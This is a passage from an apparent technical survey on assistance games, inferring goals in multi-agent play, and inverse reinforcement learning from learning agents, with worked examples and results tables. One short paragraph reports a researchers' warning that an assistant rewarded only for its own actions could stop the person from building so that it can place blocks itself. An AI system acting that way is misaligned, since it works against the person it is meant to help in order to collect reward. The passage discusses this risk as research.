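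With a fixed model of the person, the assistant's task becomes a single-agent problem with a hidden goal. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, failed because most of the assistant's changes were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with adjustments, the PPO assistant built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the block in each cell and the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the Go and chess program, uses these predictions to plan. This assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

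One of the adjustments to PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. A shared reward removes that incentive.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee, for a simpler game that lasts one step and repeats many times. The players start without a shared convention and develop one. In the long run they earn at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the original game doesn't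 allow, and the person, like the assistant, has to follow a particular algorithm.

### How good the model of the person has to be

AssistanceZero learns to help a simulated person, so its usefulness depends on how closely the simulation resembles real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. Two pursued the goal by reinforcement learning or search, and one of these approximated the usual noisy-choice formula. Three imitated recordings of five people, and three used piKL, which combines imitation with search. The table shows one model of each kind. Prediction error was measured on people building alone, and lower is better.

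| Model | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The noisy-choice model was the worst predictor of the eight, and it built far too quickly. Assistants trained with the two purely goal-driven models also did worst when paired with the other models. These results weaken the case for the methods in earlier sections that assume noisy choice, at least in tasks as long as this one.

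Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL and tested the resulting assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. When a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the remaining wrong ones. The imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline because its training included only nine recordings of expert help.

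Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as actions and another language model playing the person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea without any training. The assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants and simulates the answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

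For example, suppose the assistant is 70% sure what the user wants, success is worth 1, and asking costs 0.1. If it gets only one attempt, it should ask, because asking is worth $1-0.1=0.9$ and acting at once is worth 0.7. If the user can correct a mistake at a cost of 0.2, acting at once is worth $1-0.3\times0.2=0.94$, so it shouldn't ask. On a benchmark of household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The users were simulated, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one in the benchmark. This makes the test fairer than the kitchen experiment, although both user models were prompted language models.

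It is unclear how well such results carry over to real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects a trained assistant's ability to work with people.

Another response is to avoid inferring the goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes an assistant that maximises the person's ability to bring about changes they want, and trains it on existing text. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This approach relies less on a model of the person's goals, but an assistant that keeps the person's options open can't finish a task such as building a house.

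### People who do not know what they want

Everything above assumes the person knows $\theta$. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning their preferences by trying options, while the assistant sees only their choices. It gives conditions under which the assistant can still help. The people who do best alone aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one may choose poorly alone, but the assistant can infer from each choice how the previous one turned out.

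The assistant may also influence what the person wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change every round, but only if the changes don't depend on earlier play. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can respond to earlier play.

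## Players who infer each other's goals while they play

In an assistance game, only the person has a private goal. In other games, every player may have one, and each tries to infer the others' goals while they try to infer its own. The players can't wait for a long record of behaviour, so they have to guess after a few moves and act on their guesses in the same game.

### Reading the other player with one's own policy

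Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a simple idea: to work out what another player wants, ask what you would have wanted if you had acted that way. Their method is called Self Other-Modeling (SOM). Each agent has a neural network $f$ that takes the state, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal, and returns action probabilities:

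$$\pi(\cdot\mid s)=f(s,\;z_{\text{self}},\;\tilde z_{\text{other}}).$$

To interpret a move by the other player, the agent runs the same network from that player's position with the two goals swapped, $f(s,\tilde z_{\text{other}},z_{\text{self}})$. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$ in small steps, usually ten per move, to make the observed move more probable. On its next turn, it puts the most likely goal back into the first formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the weights only at the end of each game.

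Suppose there are three possible goals, and the network would make the observed move with probability 0.6 under the first goal and 0.2 under each of the others. If the goals start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the first goal a probability of 0.6. SOM moves its estimate in the same direction, but then acts as if the first goal were certain, so it can't hedge.

The swap also implicitly assumes that the other player already knows the agent's goal, because the agent enters its own true goal where the other player would have only a guess. The swap does not allow for a partner who chooses moves to reveal a goal.

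### Coins, recipes and doors

Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM in three small grid games with agents that ignored the other player's goal and agents that learned to predict the other's next action without inferring a goal. They also tested an agent that was told the other's true goal, to measure how much knowing it could improve performance.

In the coin game, each of two players has a colour, and there are coins in three colours. Both players receive the same reward, which is the square of the number of coins they collect between them in the first player's colour, plus the square of the number in the second player's colour, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Suppose each player picks up four coins. If each takes two of its own colour and two of its partner's, the reward is $4^2+4^2=32$. If each takes two of its own colour and one of each of the others, because it doesn't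 know which is its partner's, the reward is $3^2+3^2-2^2=14$.

The baselines collected as many coins of the useless colour as of their partner's. Two of them could predict the partner's next action about half the time, but they didn't use those predictions to work out which coins to pick up. SOM agents collected significantly more of the partner's colour than of the useless one, though still fewer than of their own.

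In the competitive recipe game, each player needs three items, and there are only enough for one player to finish. SOM won about 75–80% of its games against the baselines, which won 15–20%. It lost clearly to the agent that knew its opponent's recipe.

In the door game, a player can reach its goal only while the other stands on the matching switch, and both are rewarded when either one reaches its goal. SOM's advantage was smaller here, partly because an agent can interpret a partner's behaviour in a role only after learning to play that role itself.

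Across the three games, SOM inferred the right goal in about 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of these correct inferences came within the first five steps, early enough to be useful.

All of this depends on the other player being like the agent. In the recipe game the opponents were a different type of agent, but SOM's network had started from a pretrained network of one of those types. Raileanu and colleagues leave to future work both players who differ from the agent and partners it meets for the first time. Suppose an agent has learned to walk clockwise round a kitchen when it wants the left pot and anticlockwise when it wants the right one. If it meets a partner with the opposite habit, it will infer the wrong pot every time, and more observations will make it more confident in that mistake.

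### Conventions learned in self-play

Such habits are common because reinforcement learning often trains agents in self-play, with copies of themselves. In a cooperative game with several equally good equilibria, a pair of copies settles on one by chance. Agents from different training runs may then collide, like robots with opposite conventions at the doorway, although each does perfectly with its own copy. Inferring goals doesn't help, since each agent already knows that the other wants to get past.

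In zero-sum games such as grid soccer, this is much less of a problem, because an equilibrium policy secures at least the value of the game against any opponent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small game trees. When the human makes a mistake, the agent gets a payoff of 7 instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, but 1 instead of the expected 8 in the cooperative game.

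They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, where each soup needs three onions and earns 20 points. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained one network to imitate half of the recordings and a second to imitate the other half. One agent learned to cook alongside the first imitator. The others learned in self-play or in a small population of agents. When paired with the second imitator, which stood in for a person, the self-play agents scored far lower than they did with copies of themselves and struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the first imitator did much better.

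The failures looked like clashing conventions. In one kitchen the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model did better than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but weaker than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The analysis excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which people mostly obstructed the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite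 significant ($p=0.06$).

### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions?

These failures might also occur because an agent trained with a copy of itself sees only the situations that the two of them create. It might play badly in unfamiliar ones, even if its strategy is perfectly compatible with its partner's. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the main cause, partly because their planning agents, which can handle any state, also did badly with the simulated human.

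In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) show how the two causes can be confused. In their button game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an even-numbered bulb for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always identify the animal without a convention. Yet a Bob trained in self-play often fails with a new Alice, because he has seen only the bulbs lit by the Alice he trained with.

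They then trained ten agents separately in each Overcooked kitchen and paired them up. In a second version of the training, agents still played only with copies of themselves, but each episode began from a state that had come up when different agents played together. The table gives average scores.

| Kitchen | Standard training, own copy | Standard training, other agents | Varied starts, own copy | Varied starts, other agents |
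|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting states more than doubled the scores with other agents in two kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar states and that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. This seems right for Forced Coordination. But gaps of 71 and 44 points remain in the ring and the circuit, so the claim that the gap nearly closes in every kitchen is too strong. The test partners were also the ones whose games had supplied the starting states. These partners were programs, so we can't tell from the table how much of the agents' trouble with people has the same cause.

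Their new version of the game hides information, such as the current recipe, from some of the cooks. Experience of many different states is no longer enough in this version, and every existing method they tried performed poorly in kitchens where partners have to work out a convention as they play.

Variety in training seems to help agents play with people too. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with diverse partners and did well with humans without any human data. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) varies the kitchens instead of the partners, using a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. This worked better than varying the partners when separately trained agents played together. In a study with people, the resulting agents also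 scored higher than agents trained in a population. Carroll and colleagues had suggested something similar, reasoning that an agent that must cope with any kitchen can't rely on habits that suit only one.

An agent trained with either kind of variety still doesn't know what its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all pursued the official score, so it had never played with someone who had other preferences.

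### Altruism and what a player wants for itself

Preferences about other people are even harder to infer. Suppose Ann can wash a plate, which lets her partner serve a soup one step later. She gets a reward of $x$ for washing it, her partner gets $y$ for serving, and she weights her partner's reward by $\lambda$ relative to her own. With a discount factor of 0.9, washing is worth $x+0.9\lambda y$ to her.

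Ann's partner is Ben, for whom $y=1$, and her choices show that washing is worth 0.9 to her. She may be indifferent to plates and care about Ben as much as herself ($x=0$, $\lambda=1$). She may be selfish and enjoy washing up ($x=0.9$, $\lambda=0$). Or she may love washing up so much that she does it even though she wishes Ben ill ($x=1.8$, $\lambda=-1$). Watching Ann and Ben for longer won't show which explanation is right. But if she is paired with Cal, who gets nothing from serving soup, washing is worth just $x$ to her, and the three explanations predict values of 0, 0.9 and 1.8.

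Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a general method. In a group $g$ of $n$ players, player $i$ has the reward

$$R_{g,i}(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\in g,\,k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k),$$

where $r_i$ is its intrinsic reward and $\lambda_i$ its altruism level. If every player has $\lambda_i=-1$, the game is zero-sum, and if every player has $\lambda_i=n-1$, they all share one reward. The players already know each other's intrinsic rewards, and only the observer has to infer them.

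Player $i$ can't affect $r_k$ within a single step, because $r_k$ depends only on the state and player $k$'s own action. Altruism is therefore visible only in how a player changes the state for others, as Ann does with the plate.

At a logit equilibrium with two players, the policy of player $i$ with partner $k$ satisfies

$$\frac1\beta\log\pi_{g,i}(a\mid s)=r_i(s,a)+\lambda_i\,\bar r_{g,k}(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_{g,a}(s'\mid s)\,V_{g,i}(s')-V_{g,i}(s).$$

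Here $\bar r_{g,k}$ is the partner's average intrinsic reward, and $T_{g,a}$ gives the transition probabilities when $i$ takes action $a$ and the partner follows its usual policy. Because the altruism term depends only on the state, with one group the observer can offset a higher $\lambda_i$ by lowering $r_i$ in each state. The data therefore fit any altruism level, though the partner's reward may need adjusting too.

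### The rank condition for regrouping

In a second group $g'$, the player's $r_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the same, but the partner, the transitions and the values are different. To use this, the observer needs the two groups to behave differently enough. Villin and Dimitrakakis express this as a condition on a matrix with one row of blocks for each action:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T_{g,a_1} & I-\gamma T_{g',a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma T_{g,a_m} & I-\gamma T_{g',a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

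(The published version omits one $\gamma$ in the last row.) This is the highest rank possible, because adding a constant to one value function and subtracting it from the other always cancels out. If the two partners behaved identically, the left and right halves would be the same and the rank would be at most $|S|$.

Their main result is that if every player appears in two groups that meet this condition, the observer can recover all altruism levels exactly and all intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One extra player is enough to form the groups. In a two-player game, for example, players 1, 2 and 3 can form three pairs, which gives each player two different partners.

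The theorem seems to need an exception, though. Suppose every player has an altruism level of −1, and add the same bonus to everyone's intrinsic reward in some state. Each player gains the bonus and loses the average of the others' bonuses, which is the same amount, so nobody's effective reward changes and the observer can't detect the bonus, however the players are regrouped. If everyone's level is −0.9, the bonus changes effective rewards by only a tenth of its size, so it would be hard to detect from limited data.

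The paper also assumes that the logit equilibrium is unique, which is not true in the Stag Hunt. This matters for methods that compute the equilibrium for a candidate reward and compare it with the data.

### The Bayesian method and its results

One of the two methods in the paper does exactly that, and it is slow. The other avoids computing equilibria. For each group, it first samples joint policies that could plausibly have produced the recorded play. It then scores a candidate reward $R$ by how far each sampled policy $\pi$ is from a noisy response to itself:

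$$\Delta_R(\pi)=\max_i\sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad \sigma_i(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta Q^\pi_i(s,a)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $\Delta_R$ is zero at a logit equilibrium. The method multiplies the prior probability of $R$ by the average of $e^{-c\Delta_R(\pi)}$ for each group, where $c$ sets how close to equilibrium the observer expects the players to be. It also averages over possible values of the inverse temperature. To find probable rewards, it repeatedly takes a small step towards higher probability and adds random noise.

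This approach still relies on a behavioural model, though a softer one, because rewards score well only if the players come close to logit choice. Villin and Dimitrakakis, however, describe it as doing without such a model.

In the main test, four simulated players took turns in groups of three in random games with 512 states. Every method had 200 recordings in total. The table gives squared errors, scaled so that random guessing would score 1. MAMQL (Haynam and colleagues) and MA-AIRL (Yu and colleagues) used an adapted version of the reward model.

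| Method | Groups observed | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sampling | 4 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Policy sampling | 1 | 0.352 | 0.474 |
| Equilibrium computation | 4 | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| Equilibrium computation | 1 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 1.526 |
| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 1.555 |

(The paper's heading for the last column also has a factor of 1,000, which doesn't fit this scale and may be a misprint.)

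Regrouping helped the policy-sampling method a great deal. The fourth row is surprising because one group shouldn't be enough to separate altruism from intrinsic reward. The prior probably made the difference. The observer knew that intrinsic rewards lie between 0 and 1 and expected moderate values, which excludes many of the rewards that would otherwise fit. This method was much less reliable in four-player games. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior almost uniform in a 2025 preprint, the estimates of intrinsic reward were no better than guessing. In their main test, computing equilibria took about 16 times as long as policy sampling.

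In a second experiment, three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small Overcooked kitchen. One wanted to deliver soup, another to cook it, and the third liked both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an artificial partner and varied its altruism from −8 to 8. The partner that used rewards inferred from all three pairs behaved almost exactly like one that knew the true rewards. With MAMQL's rewards, raising the partner's altruism didn't make the remaining chef better off and sometimes made things worse, because the partner worked harder toward the wrong goal.

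The chefs followed the assumed model, in which players know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic toward every colleague, but people often meet neither condition.

### What players believe about each other

A player who doesn't know a teammate's goal may act in ways that only its beliefs can explain. Suppose a medic can enter a building to attempt a rescue, which is worth 10 if her teammate follows and nothing otherwise, or stay outside, which is worth 4. She thinks he has a 30% chance of following, so entering is worth 3 and she stays outside. An observer who assumes she knew he would follow concludes that the rescue is worth less than 4 to her, while one who models her uncertainty concludes only that it is worth less than $4/0.3$, or about 13.

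Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) developed this second approach in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, where theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others want and believe. The observer starts with a list of reward profiles a player might have. At each moment of the recording, it computes how probable each profile would look to a teammate who had seen the play so far. It then infers one player's reward at a time with a standard single-agent method, simulating the other player using these changing beliefs. In a simulated search-and-rescue task for two players, the method recovered the rewards whether or not the teammates knew each other's goals at the start. The results depended heavily on which profiles were on the list.

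In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to players deciding whether to cooperate. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" values another player's payoff only to the extent that it believes the other does the same. Suppose helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and the player weights the partner's payoff by its belief $b$ that the partner is a reciprocator. It helps if $3b>1$, so at $b=0.25$ it refuses. Suppose also that a reciprocator would help 90% of the time and a selfish player 10%. If the partner then helps, Bayes' rule raises $b$ to 0.75 and the player starts helping too. In simulated evolution, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted fixed strategies like tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation in a wider range of conditions.

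Reciprocity of this kind would mislead an observer who relies on regrouping. Suppose Ann has no feelings about washing plates. She cares about Ben as much as herself because he has helped her before, and she doesn't care about Cal at all. This time Cal gets 0.5 from serving soup. Washing a plate is worth 0.9 to Ann with Ben and nothing with Cal. An observer who assumes that her altruism never changes would solve $x+0.9\lambda=0.9$ and $x+0.45\lambda=0$, and get $\lambda=2$ and $x=-0.9$. Ann would then appear to dislike washing plates and to care about her partners twice as much as herself. This explanation fits both pairs exactly, so the observer would need to see her with a third partner to have a chance of noticing the mistake.

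## Players who are still learning when they are observed

Players can change what they do because they are learning, even when their goals stay the same. In matching pennies, their play can keep changing forever. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 wins 1 from player 2, and if they differ, player 2 wins 1 from player 1. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

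Suppose they play ten rounds a day and both use Hedge, a learning rule that favours actions that would have earned more so far. Each round changes a player's log-odds of showing heads by a small constant $\eta$ times the advantage of heads over tails. If player 2 shows heads with probability $q$, heads has an average advantage of $2(2q-1)$ for player 1. Player 1 starts at 80% heads and player 2 at 50%. Player 2 learns to show tails, player 1 then does the same, and player 2 switches back to heads. With $\eta=0.01$, both players return to their starting probabilities after ten weeks, if we ignore luck in individual rounds and a slight growth in the swings.

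| Day | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 9 | 72% | 28% |
| 18 | 50% | 20% |
| 26 | 28% | 28% |
| 35 | 20% | 50% |
| 44 | 28% | 72% |
| 53 | 50% | 80% |
| 61 | 72% | 72% |
| 70 | 80% | 50% |

Over the whole cycle, each player shows heads half the time and all four combinations of coins are equally common, as at the equilibrium. But the players never both have a 50% chance of showing heads on the same day. Low regret allows this because it restricts only the play pooled across days.

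### What the observer gets wrong

An observer who pools the ten weeks and assumes an equilibrium concludes that both players are indifferent between heads and tails. This is true on average, but the observer can't tell from it which player wants to match, or whether either cares about the outcome. The observer would also predict a 50% chance of heads tomorrow, even if player 1 is playing heads with probability 80% by then.

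Pooling only part of the cycle is worse. During the first 18 days, player 1 shows heads about 70% of the time and player 2 about 30%. These are equilibrium frequencies for a zero-sum game in which player 1 loses more than twice as much from a mismatch when it shows tails as when it shows heads. In the true game, player 1 loses the same amount from a mismatch whichever side it shows.

Assuming a noisy equilibrium for each day separately doesn't help either. On day 61, both players mostly show heads, so both seem to want to match. On day 9, player 1 mostly shows heads and player 2 mostly shows tails, so both seem to want to differ. Both players' apparent goals reverse every two and a half weeks, and the observer is always wrong about one player.

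### How change can be evidence

The changes themselves are much more informative. Between days 44 and 61, player 2 mostly shows heads and player 1 moves towards heads, so player 1 wants to match. Player 1 stops moving when player 2 is at 50%, so it doesn't like heads for its own sake. More precisely, if winning or losing a round is worth $v$ or $-v$ to player 1 and showing heads is worth an extra $h$, its log-odds change in each round by

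$$\eta\,\big[2v(2q-1)+h\big].$$

The observer can get $\eta h$ from the days when $q=0.5$ and then $\eta v$ from the other days. As with the inverse temperature, the observer needs to know the learning rate $\eta$ to find the size of the payoffs. The observer must also assume that players move towards better actions rather than worse ones.

The changes are hard to measure, though, because Player 1's probability moves by at most three percentage points a day, while the standard error from ten rounds is about 16 points. The observer has to pool several days of data to detect a change, but not so many days that the changes cancel out.

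### Inferring a reward from two successive policies

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) worked out what an observer can infer from a single agent whose policy improves during the recording. They wanted the observer to outperform the agent it had watched.

They assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements. The learner calculates the action values $Q^{\pi_1}$ of its current policy $\pi_1$, including a bonus for the entropy of its future choices, and then switches to

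$$\pi_2(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)\big).$$

The logarithm of $\pi_2$ therefore gives the observer the action values, apart from an unknown number for each state. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\Big[\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\big\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big].$$

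The second term appears because the learner calculated its action values as if it would continue with $\pi_1$. The formula gives the true reward up to potential shaping if the observer knows $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities. The observer could learn just as much from a noisy player that had settled, but this method avoids the wait. Observing further policy improvements adds no information in principle, because shaping leaves all of them unchanged, though it helps to average out errors when the observer has to estimate the policies from recorded actions.

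Jacq and colleagues tested the formula in a small grid world where the best possible score was 5.68. The learner started with random choices, which scored −19.7, and reached 0.72 after one improvement. The observer inferred a reward from these two policies, and optimizing that reward was enough to reach 5.68.

In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 state–action pairs after each update and assumed an inverse temperature of 1.4 when the true value was 3.3. Three of the four learners didn't use soft policy improvement.

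| How the learner changed its policy | Updates | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random mixtures of uniform and optimal play | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer does at least as well as the learner, whichever method the learner uses. With Q-learning, the observer's average was slightly lower than the learner's, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. The last row is a fairly easy test because the learner's policies already included the optimal one.

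### Regressing policy changes on reward features

Real learners sometimes perform worse before they improve. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that seems to increase its reward most steeply. Too large a step in this direction can still lower the reward.

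Let the reward be a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\omega$, and let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the policy after $t$ updates. Then

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t\,G_t\,\omega,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Each column of the matrix $G_t$ shows how the parameters would have to change for the learner to collect more of one feature. An observer who knows everything except $\omega$ can find it by least squares:

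$$\hat\omega=\Big(\sum_t\eta_t^2\,G_t^{\top}G_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t\eta_t\,G_t^{\top}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

The calculation for matching pennies was a simple case of this regression, with the learner's log-odds as the parameter and two features, winning and showing heads. The matrix in the formula has an inverse only if the learner's updates distinguish between the features. Once the learner has settled, $G_t\omega=0$, and weights of zero explain its behaviour as well as the true ones.

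In practice the observer sees only states and actions. The algorithm first uses the recordings from each stage to fit a policy and estimate $G_t$. It then alternates between solving for the learning rates and solving for the weights. The scale of the weights is again arbitrary, so Ramponi and colleagues normalise them before comparing them with the true ones.

Part of their error bound shrinks with more recordings of each policy but not with more updates. This didn't seem to matter in a grid world with five kinds of terrain. When the observer knew the learner's policy parameters, five short recordings per policy were enough to recover the weights after several updates. With estimated parameters, the method also worked for learners that didn't follow the gradient, including Q-learning. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed with the gradient learner and needed more updates with two of the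 other learners.

The new method also inferred useful rewards in two simulated robot tasks, while the older one failed in one of them, which involved a hopping robot. However, the new method only had to estimate two weights for the hopper, one for forward movement and one for effort, whereas the older method had to learn the reward as a neural network.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for features. The method assumes that the agent learns with REINFORCE, a simple gradient method, at a small, known learning rate. It trains a neural network to predict rewards for each state that would have produced the observed changes in policy.

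They handle the problem of measuring these changes by grouping $B$ successive recordings and fitting one policy to each group. If each recording has $T$ steps and successive policies differ by at most $\epsilon$, they bound the squared error of the fitted policy by

$$\frac{4\gamma(B-1)\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{BT}+2\epsilon^2(B-1)^2,$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $\delta$ controls how often the bound may fail. Larger groups reduce the middle term, which comes from limited data, and increase the other two, which come from mixing different policies. The bound is extremely loose for the values in the experiment, $B=15$ and $\gamma=0.999$. The first term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible squared error, unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00002.

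The method still worked well on a 7 × 7 grid. After 5,000 recordings, agents trained on the inferred reward scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for agents trained on the true one. The first 750 recordings were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. The estimates were least certain in states the learner rarely visited. The observer also had to guess the size of the learner's policy network. Using 8 or 24 hidden units instead of the true 16 made no difference, but using 32 lowered the score to 46.9.

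### When a learner reveals more than an expert

Someone who already knows how a task works has no reason to experiment. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) compares such a person with one who is still learning how the task works.

In one example, a person chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. If each action gives either fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer one action, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning responds to the fruit they just got, so their next choice is informative. Suppose the learner values the fruit they like at 1, the other fruit at −1 and an untried action at 0, and chooses with an inverse temperature of 1. After getting an apple, an apple lover repeats the action with probability 73%, and a banana lover does so with probability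 27%. If an observer who started at 50% sees the person repeat the action, the probability they assign to the person liking apples rises to 73%. When each action reliably gives one fruit, a person who knows which action gives which fruit is more informative than a learner, because their first choice shows which fruit they want.

A learner can reveal potential-based shaping, because a bonus for entering a state attracts the learner until they experience the later loss that cancels it. Giles and Chan tested this with four rewards that differed only by shaping. With an inverse temperature of 5, the observer became almost certain of the correct reward within 500 recordings. The learners studied by Jacq and colleagues don't reveal shaping, because they know the exact action values of their current policy at every update and so are never misled by a temporary bonus.

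In a grid world with 25 possible rewards, learners were sometimes more informative than settled players at an inverse temperature of 2, but less informative at 10. In small random environments, each recording of a learner contained less information on average than a recording of a settled player, but all the recordings together contained more, because a learner reacts to many different experiences while a settled player keeps behaving the same way.

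The observer benefits only if it knows that the player is learning. In the grid world, an observer that treated a Q-learner as settled gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4% after 181 recordings. Treating a settled player as a learner was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less harm. The observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong values for one of the rule's parameters. All these learners were simulated, and the observer knew their initial estimates, which would be difficult to know with people.

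### What the observer can guarantee without knowing the learning rule

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer can infer about a learner's reward function with only a general assumption about how well the learner learns. The observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards, and predicts the reward function before every round.

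The first case is a learner who repeatedly chooses among the same actions, with fixed rewards between 0 and 1, and whose total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, where $f(T)/T$ goes to zero. One measure of the observer's performance is its best-response error, the total reward someone would lose by acting on the observer's predictions instead of always taking the best action.

A very simple method does well on this measure. In each round, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for whatever the learner did last and 0 for everything else. Someone acting on these predictions copies the learner one round late. They therefore lose what the learner loses, plus at most 1 for the first round, when there is nothing to copy:

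$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[R(a^*)-R(\hat a_t)\big]\ \le\ 1+f(T).$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a_t$ is the best action according to the prediction for round $t$. If the learner loses 30 points over 1,000 rounds, the copier loses at most 31.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that the same argument works with several states, with $|S|$ in place of 1. This seems to require an environment where mistakes can be undone. Suppose the first action leads either to a room that gives a reward of 1 in every later round or to a room that gives none. A copier that guesses wrong then loses almost $T$ points, but if the learner chose the right room at once, the bound would allow a loss of only 3.

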